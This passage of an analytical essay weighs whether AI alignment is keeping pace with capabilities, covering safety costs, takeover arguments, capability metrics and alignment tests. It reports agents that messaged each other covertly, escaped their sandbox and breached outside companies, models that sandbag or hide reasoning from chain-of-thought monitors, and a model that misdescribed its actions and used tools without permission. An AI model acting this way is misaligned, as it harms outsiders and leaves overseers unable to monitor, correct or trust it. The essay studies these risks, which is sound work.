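All three could look much alike at K = 100, so the tax at one level is weak evidence of the tax later. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to peak partway through its development. A powerless technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because the research is done. In between, developers have to take precautions and also do the research that will make those precautions easy. The tax could also have several peaks, or none if people finished the safety research early.

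He thinks the height of the peak matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to meet, while spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one. For example, a company that has spent 100 on capabilities and 10 on safety meets a tax of 10%. Suppose its next model brings capabilities spending (K) to 110, where the required tax is 30%. The company now needs a total of 33 for safety, so it must add 23 for safety and only 10 for capabilities, which means about 70% of its new spending goes to safety.

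In the race model, S is then the highest level of capability for which a developer has already done the necessary safety work. Where the amount of work needed rises steeply with capability, a developer can do a great deal and raise S very little, but S can jump far ahead once that amount levels off, as it does after a once-and-done solution. Steady progress on today's systems would therefore be poor evidence of steady progress near the threshold.

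Cotton-Barratt places the peak for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence. Earlier systems can do less damage, and by the time of strong superintelligence, developers should have a general theory and plenty of practice. He also thinks automated capability research is most likely to outrun automated safety research in this middle period. If he is right, people might align a handover system with moderate effort, only for it to immediately face the part of the problem that requires the most effort.

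No amount of spending removes all risk, so he draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might accept. The curves run close together when people understand a technology well. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. He acknowledges that the simple model leaves out safety work that can begin only once capabilities reach a certain level, and work that takes time regardless of the budget.

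The computing overhead of one real safeguard is now public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts it at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, not counting the research behind it. OpenAI says that such monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities increase, so it does not regard this 20% as all that safety requires.

### How hard alignment is

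Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five labels running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. A 2026 post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, adds rough estimates of how much work the levels on the scale would take.

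| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in all |
| AI safety and alignment since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The post's author got most of these figures by asking AI models for rough estimates, so only the large differences mean much. P versus NP has taken far less work than Apollo but comes later on the scale, because it may need an idea that more funding wouldn't produce. The author guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. With the post's central estimate of 10,000 person-years so far, that implies 50,000–100,000 in all, more than steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. This calculation assumes that progress is proportional to effort, and it would be badly wrong if alignment depended on a missing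 idea, as P versus NP may. Even on the author's view, the field is very likely not on course to finish in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem for two decades, is much more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training rewards behaviour and can't install a chosen goal. By analogy, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food. A superintelligence would likewise have options that never came up in training, and a goal that had only resembled the intended one could then lead to very different results. Training a system not to have dangerous-looking thoughts may only hide them. Many of the problems also don't appear in weaker, harmless systems, so researchers would have to solve them on their first attempt with a dangerous one. MIRI's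 research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

MIRI's argument allows for good behaviour in today's AI, so such behaviour is weak evidence against it. For the same reason, it is hard to say what result short of a superintelligence would count against the argument. MIRI's claim is also about superintelligence built with something like current methods and understanding. Someone who expects handover systems to replace those methods before superintelligence is built could accept the claim and still think the overall risk is much lower.

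Other researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. In race-model terms, he thinks existing methods would probably be enough.

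Their best argument is based on how developers now train AI. In the 2010s, many researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself, and it was unclear how such a system would learn human values. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which Garriga-Alonso thinks gives them a fairly good understanding of human values from the outset. Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, and is hopeful about using weaker, aligned models to supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says basic versions of this oversight have worked better than he expected.

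Garriga-Alonso also rejects the idea that there is only one attempt at alignment. He expects people to fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. New models need a great deal of capital, they improve rather slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. This argument concerns the threshold more than alignment methods. If danger rises gradually, there will be serious but survivable failures to learn from. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was one such failure, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. The attack also showed that models which understand human wishes can still act against them, as MIRI would expect.

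The optimists' evidence comes from systems that humans can still mostly check. Jan Leike, who sees incremental progress as a real advantage, says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger considers overseeing systems smarter than humans the crucial, untested problem. Greenblatt expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability. The optimists' evidence therefore applies mainly to aligning a handover system, while MIRI's argument is about what comes after.

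The published probabilities can't settle the matter, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure applies only if governments don't step in, and Amodei's 25% is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also believes that safe AI is possible, but doubts that companies will build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors.

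## Why alignment has to come first and then keep pace

People usually make a technology safe by using it and fixing what goes wrong, as they did with steam engines over about two centuries. The race model says that this won't work for x-risk-capable AI, for four reasons:

1. A misaligned x-risk-capable system would probably cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe.
3. No other safeguard would reliably prevent it.
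4. Somebody will build such a system once it is possible to build one.

If all four premises are true, alignment has to be ready before the first such system exists. The argument matters even if the premises are uncertain. Suppose alignment isn't ready, and each premise has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%, which is very high for an existential catastrophe.

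### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with almost any long-term goal in the real world would have reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. It wouldn't need to hate people to do this, just as the chess program Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. People would be an obstacle if they might switch the system off, change its goal or build a rival. They could also die as a side effect, for example if fast-growing machinery gave off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable. MIRI doesn't expect a superintelligence to keep people as trading partners either, and compares this to how people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

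But a misaligned system doesn't have to pursue anything on that scale. It might flatter its users, or cheat on a test and stop once it had its score. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson describes AI that seeks reward for its current task and has no motive to help with alignment research, but doesn't sabotage that research or hide what it's doing. He thinks people would probably notice this.

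MIRI's argument is therefore strongest for systems that persistently pursue distant outcomes. Developers are trying to build such systems because long projects require them. Nobody knows how often training would produce one with a dangerous long-term goal rather than one that only seeks high scores. But the race model holds even if the dangerous proportion is low. Suppose each misaligned x-risk-capable system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If developers build five and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%.

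### Warnings and second chances

An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so people would have to correct the problem beforehand, and they might not get the chance. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and intentions until it could strike decisively. It could also move fast. At a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed and so do about two centuries of thinking in a week, although experiments would slow them down.

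However, weaker systems should give some warning through failures that people survive. For a warning to help, somebody has to notice it, understand it and act on it, and the correction has to keep working above the threshold. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, one warning leads to a lasting correction only 41% of the time. With three independent warnings, the chance of at least one lasting correction rises to 79%.

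The warnings may not be independent, though, because one flaw could defeat every correction. MIRI argues that a test in which a system has no real chance to take over can't show what it would do if it had one. You can't learn how a candidate would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Researchers who train away all the misbehaviour they can see might end up with a system that behaves well only as long as it has to.

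The same doubt applies to people. Carlsmith thinks people are comfortable with one another largely because society limits what any individual can do. History doesn't show that humans routinely turn down a good chance to take over.

Experts can also be badly wrong the first time they try something at full scale. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a 6-megaton blast and got 15 megatons, and the unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Humanity survived that mistake and could learn from it. MIRI fears that nobody would survive a comparable surprise from a superintelligence. If so, warnings from weaker systems help mainly with failures that don't depend on a real opportunity to take over.

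### Safeguards other than alignment

Even if a misaligned system tried to cause serious damage, better-defended infrastructure, limits on what it is allowed to do, and close monitoring might stop it.

Fire is an encouraging precedent in some ways. A single person can start a fire for nothing, yet cities are liveable. According to figures cited in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost $55 billion to fire. But people developed those protections over millennia, and AI developers may have only a few years.

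*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in tests OpenAI ran after the July attack, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions the company uses in ChatGPT. That is a large improvement, but a company runs a model many times. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs without these safeguards and in 0.01% with them. Over 10,000 protected runs, the chance of at least one attack is still 63%. The world can survive one attack by a current model but might not survive one by an x-risk-capable model.

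MIRI objects that limits strict enough to contain a superintelligence would also make it useless. One could bury it deep underground with no connections, but companies build AI because they want it to have large effects on the world. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, seeks a middle course in which people control both the motivations and the options of AI systems well enough to use the systems' labour safely. Limits on a system's options can then make up for some uncertainty about its motivations.

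The race model is compatible with this, because these safeguards also extend the safety range. Alignment and the other safeguards would together have to be good enough by the time capabilities reach the threshold.

### Stopping at the line

Developers could also stop short of the threshold, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure". MIRI wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt, and argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A developer that believed this would have no reason to build one.

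Developers disagree about the danger, and the least worried may decide for everyone. Suppose ten developers are able to cross the threshold, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. A careful company that stops by itself doesn't stop the other nine. Whether an agreement could hold them all back depends on how intense their rivalry is and how well they could check on one another.

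A halt also needs a plan for what comes next. Carlsmith treats it as a "waystation", a milestone from which people still have to reach a good outcome. By his account, MIRI's leaders would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. He warns that enhanced humans might not be safe if they had the opportunities to take over that make AI dangerous. Nielsen worries instead that greater intelligence of any kind brings dangerous technologies closer.

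### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

The attack of July 2026 bears on all four premises. By OpenAI's account, agents in training found ways in May to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. One of its teams saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed several gaps. This also happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents were in contact again. Over the next few days they broke into Modal and Hugging Face. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers.

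Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials the agents used when OpenAI asked it to, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says its customers' data was safe. People contained the attack, but only about seven weeks after a team at OpenAI had seen the first signs.

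Much of this account comes from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the early warnings.

Sceptics of the takeover argument can point out that OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to attempts to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Many agents kept attacking for days after they had an answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would reject it, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to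 break things". Some agents described the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

MIRI's side can point to other agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. This is a small-scale example of the pattern MIRI's argument predicts. The agents also harmed outsiders without intending to, so their lack of a plan to take over is only somewhat reassuring.

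Both sides have some evidence about warnings. OpenAI learned from the attack, isolated the model responsible and began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. People can only study incidents they survived, so a record of contained incidents is weak evidence about systems above the threshold, though this incident is better evidence of how slowly a leading company can react.

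The attack does little to weaken the case for other safeguards, because OpenAI had not applied many of its usual protections to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it improved that monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

The incident provides the least evidence about whether somebody would build an AI system capable of causing an existential catastrophe. OpenAI paused some of its training, which shows that a leading company can stop for a while, but its rivals were free to continue. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

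### Why one aligned system is not enough

Even if developers align the first x-risk-capable system, the method they used may fail on its successor. The successor will have more ability, different training and probably more access. It will also have options that the first system never had, and its work will be harder to check.

Behaviour can change even without a large jump in scale. The research model that drove the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, whose agents played a smaller part. This comparison is rough, since OpenAI may have run the two models' agents in different numbers. Training can also make a system more capable and less aligned at the same time. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them.

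People might not have to align every successor themselves, because a handover system could help align the next system, which could help with the one after that. If each system has a 95% chance of aligning its successor, a chain of ten handovers has about a 60% chance of holding. At 99% per handover, the chance is about 90%. With any fixed chance of failure, however small, a long enough chain will almost certainly break.

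A chain of handovers can last indefinitely only if the handovers become more reliable. Suppose the first has a 5% chance of failing and each later one has half the chance of the one before. The chain then has about a 90% chance of holding, however long it is.

Davidson thinks that alignment could improve in a self-reinforcing way. AI that is aligned enough to do good alignment research would produce better-aligned successors, which would do better research in turn. AI below that level would make little progress, because it would either sabotage the work or do only what earned it reward. If he is right, a modest difference in how well people align the first system could lead to a very large difference in how well later systems are aligned.

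The chain breaks if a system passes on a flaw that is harmless at its own level but dangerous in a more capable successor. It also breaks if automated capability research moves too fast for automated alignment research to keep up. People can also break it, since an owner might build a proposed successor even after an honest system tells them it has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A break is hard to repair because people would be relying on a misaligned system for advice about the next one.

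The July attack illustrates another weakness. One agent paused because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A system that supervises its successors would have to resist this kind of pressure from systems more capable than itself.

MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for work as difficult as alignment research. This objection doesn't apply to a chain that starts with an aligned system. But people would have to know that the first system was aligned, and MIRI doubts that they could verify this with any test.

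### Harms that aligned systems can still cause

If the chain held forever, AI would always do what its users intended, but some users intend harm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that an entirely obedient but extraordinarily powerful system could do great damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked people in Japan with nerve gas in the 1990s. For Nielsen, the important question is how much power AI gives, whether a person or the AI itself uses it.

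Nielsen's 2025 essay develops the point with Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He suggests there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but superintelligence might quickly make discoveries that would otherwise have taken centuries. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove the refusals from openly available models at little cost, and armed forces will want models without them.

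Nielsen concludes that alignment is only a subsidiary goal. He compares it to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs strong arms but will eventually get slower by training nothing else. Companies already pay for alignment because it makes their products more attractive, so he thinks an additional person would usually do more good working on governance or defences against dangerous technologies.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment is the goal after all. Such a system could presumably also stop anyone from using a recipe for ruin. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and a well-funded one, though he admitted the issue is complicated. His case depends heavily on companies paying for the right kind of alignment. Customers pay for good behaviour they can see, but MIRI worries about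 systems that behave well until they have a chance to take over. If the market neglects that problem, alignment could still be what people most lack. If Nielsen is right, the race model's two conditions still have to be met, but meeting them would not be enough.

Obedient AI could also concentrate power. Governments need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government could replace these people with AI. The better the AI was aligned with the government's wishes, the weaker this check would become. A government that drew its revenue from AI would also have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil money and depend less on their people.

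The paper's main concern is that humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't meet their basic needs.

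Solutions in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely for that income on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual human disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

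Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power in this way if alignment were solved. People would still own the capital, so the income from AI would go to them, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them of what was coming, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

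This is a good reply to the claim about all of humanity, but it would be little comfort to most people, who are neither leaders nor large owners of capital. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it. And people may not choose truthful advisers. When Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the disempowerment of everyone, he imagined many people preferring AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and he found the case more convincing than he had expected. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions gradual scenarios, because they combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI damaged economies and states badly enough, they might be unable to supply the chips and electricity that further progress requires.

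Davidson also thinks people could use AI to help them deal with gradual problems as they appeared. How well this works depends on how much time they get, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. Nielsen agrees that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations. Over thousands of years, societies developed the rule of law and the separation of powers while individuals gained far more destructive power. But experts and institutions can fail to see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Governments, courts and voters might therefore need a slower pace of AI development even if alignment were keeping up.

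## Measuring progress in capabilities and in alignment

To find out whether alignment is keeping up with capabilities, researchers would have to measure both and compare them. They have good measures of capabilities, although the best known is running out of sufficiently hard tasks. For alignment, they have many separate tests, and most of the published results come from the companies that built the models.

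### Measuring capabilities

METR's *time horizon* expresses a model's capabilities as a length of time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

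Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold, so the apparent speed of progress depends on how reliable the model must be. The intervals also overlap.

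The trend is clearer over longer periods. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. With METR's older and smaller set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or between fourfold and fivefold growth a year. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

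METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has too few long ones. As of October 6, 2026, the last update logged in the data file was from May 8, so the data don't include GPT-6 Astra.

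METR has compared newer models with earlier ones in words. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic had also told METR that the new model solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. These statements indicate that capabilities are still rising, but not how fast.

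The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, works around the shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Its statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. Because many systems take several of the same tests, Epoch can put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale and extend it upwards by adding harder ones. In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that the top score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

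A point on this index has no fixed meaning outside it, so a system at 167 is not "11% more capable" than one at 150. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Mowshowitz writes that five points on it roughly double a model's chance of succeeding at a given task. This makes more sense as a doubling of the odds, since a chance above one half can't double. A model that succeeds one time in five would then succeed one time in three after gaining five points. Anthropic reports that a steeper trend now fits its scores better than the one-time jump it described earlier.

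The index rises roughly linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially, but both may describe the same progress, because the shape of the line depends on the scale. Neither scale shows at what score or time horizon a misaligned system would become x-risk-capable, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

### What alignment tests measure

In most alignment tests, testers put a model in a simulated situation, such as a computer network with a password it has no permission to use, and record how often it misbehaves. To test for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by unintended means, they can set a task with no legitimate solution, so that any "success" must involve cheating. To test honesty, they can compare a model's account of its work with the log of what it did. They can also check its behaviour against a written specification of how it should behave, such as Anthropic's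 constitution for its Claude models. A model can pass this last kind of test and still misbehave in a situation that the specification's writers didn't foresee.

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit in simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. The company had also widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the audit covered almost 2,000 scenarios, and that Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026), the attempts Anthropic found were minor, and the model reported them itself.

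A relative reduction doesn't reveal the starting point, since a fall from 20% to 3% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.03% are both 85%. A separate test gives actual rates. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox:

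| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the last two models could be, since it comes to about four cases in 1,800 scenarios. A test of this size also can't rule out rare failures. Even if a model behaved perfectly in 2,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15% at the 95% confidence level, or 1,500 failures in a million runs.

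Opus 5.5 did not improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a comparison of AI agents. Anthropic had switched off the extra safeguards it uses in its products. This is mainly a misuse problem, but it shows how a single "alignment score" would hide weaknesses like this one.

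According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

An outside test gave contrary results. Britain's AI Security Institute put OpenAI's models through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive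 developers, and in some runs it continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

The two results are compatible, because everyday programming offers fewer opportunities to misbehave than an exercise in attacking computers. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It counted only completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so an older model might have scored zero because it tried and failed or because it never tried. Some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore reflect greater capability, though the harm to the software's owner would be the same.

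### How readable a model's reasoning is

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can use this text, called the *chain of thought*, to see why a model did something and sometimes to stop an action before it happens. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from such evidence, not how often misbehaviour occurs, so it can get worse while behaviour gets better.

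OpenAI reports that this happened with Astra. The model controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade detection, it could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, without the monitors detecting it. It could also get some acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

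*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies METR's time-horizon measure to a model that must answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. It puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the estimate is rough. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, models can do tasks of this length without visible reasoning years earlier than forecast, which makes OpenAI's limit on evasion less reassuring.

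Lower monitorability also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a flag records only the misbehaviour that a monitor noticed. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of the first model's offences and 40 of the second's, the second gets half as many flags without behaving any better. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, since OpenAI saw the evasion mostly when it had asked for it. But as Transformer points out, OpenAI admits in the system card that it would probably fail to catch the model if it sandbagged covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it disliked.

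### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor. But it fell slightly short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it described its work to the user, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous one, and that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also used outside tools and services without asking, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use further training to reward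 the right behaviour.

In race-model terms, this is a rare case where a company compared a model with the company's own safety range and found the model outside it. The standard was for public release, which is much stricter than the standard for preventing an existential catastrophe. The case also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. A chart of only released models will leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, so progress in alignment will look smoother than it was.

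### Whether the tests measure alignment

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score based on standard benchmarks, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and models that know more tend to do better on it. A developer could therefore report higher scores as safety progress even if it had only made its models more capable. The paper recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report this correlation and look for measures that don't simply rise with capability.

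The newer tests are less open to this objection because they measure what a model chooses to do more than what it knows. If alignment scores merely followed capability, they should move in one direction as models improve. But sandbox violations fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, while unauthorised attacks in the British tests rose from GPT-5.5 to Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra got better in one respect and worse in others. The tests still depend partly on capability, because a more capable model can find more ways out of a sandbox and can more easily work out that someone is testing it.

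This ability to recognise tests is now the more serious threat. Help Net Security reports that both versions of Claude 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model doesn't express. An investigator examines each audit conversation with interpretability tools, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 32% of conversations scored this high for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

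cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A rough calculation puts a size on the problem. Take the pessimistic assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises sandbox tests as often as audits. The violations then all come from the remaining tests. Mythos 5.1's rate in those would be 21% divided by 0.65, or about 32%, and Mythos 5.2's would be 3.1% divided by 0.57, or about 5%. So even on this assumption, most of the improvement between the two models is real.

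The calculation would give a much worse result if the model recognised more of the tests. If it recognised 95% of them, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 62% in the tests it didn't recognise. The calculation also assumes that the tests a model recognises are no more tempting than the rest. If the scenarios models recognise are the ones that offer a great deal of power, their good behaviour in those scenarios is little evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity.

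Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes a target is simulated may attack it because it thinks this will harm nobody, and the British institute says such beliefs could have influenced Astra. But if the belief is false, the attack can do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

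Records of real behaviour avoid some of these difficulties, but what they show depends on what people search for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

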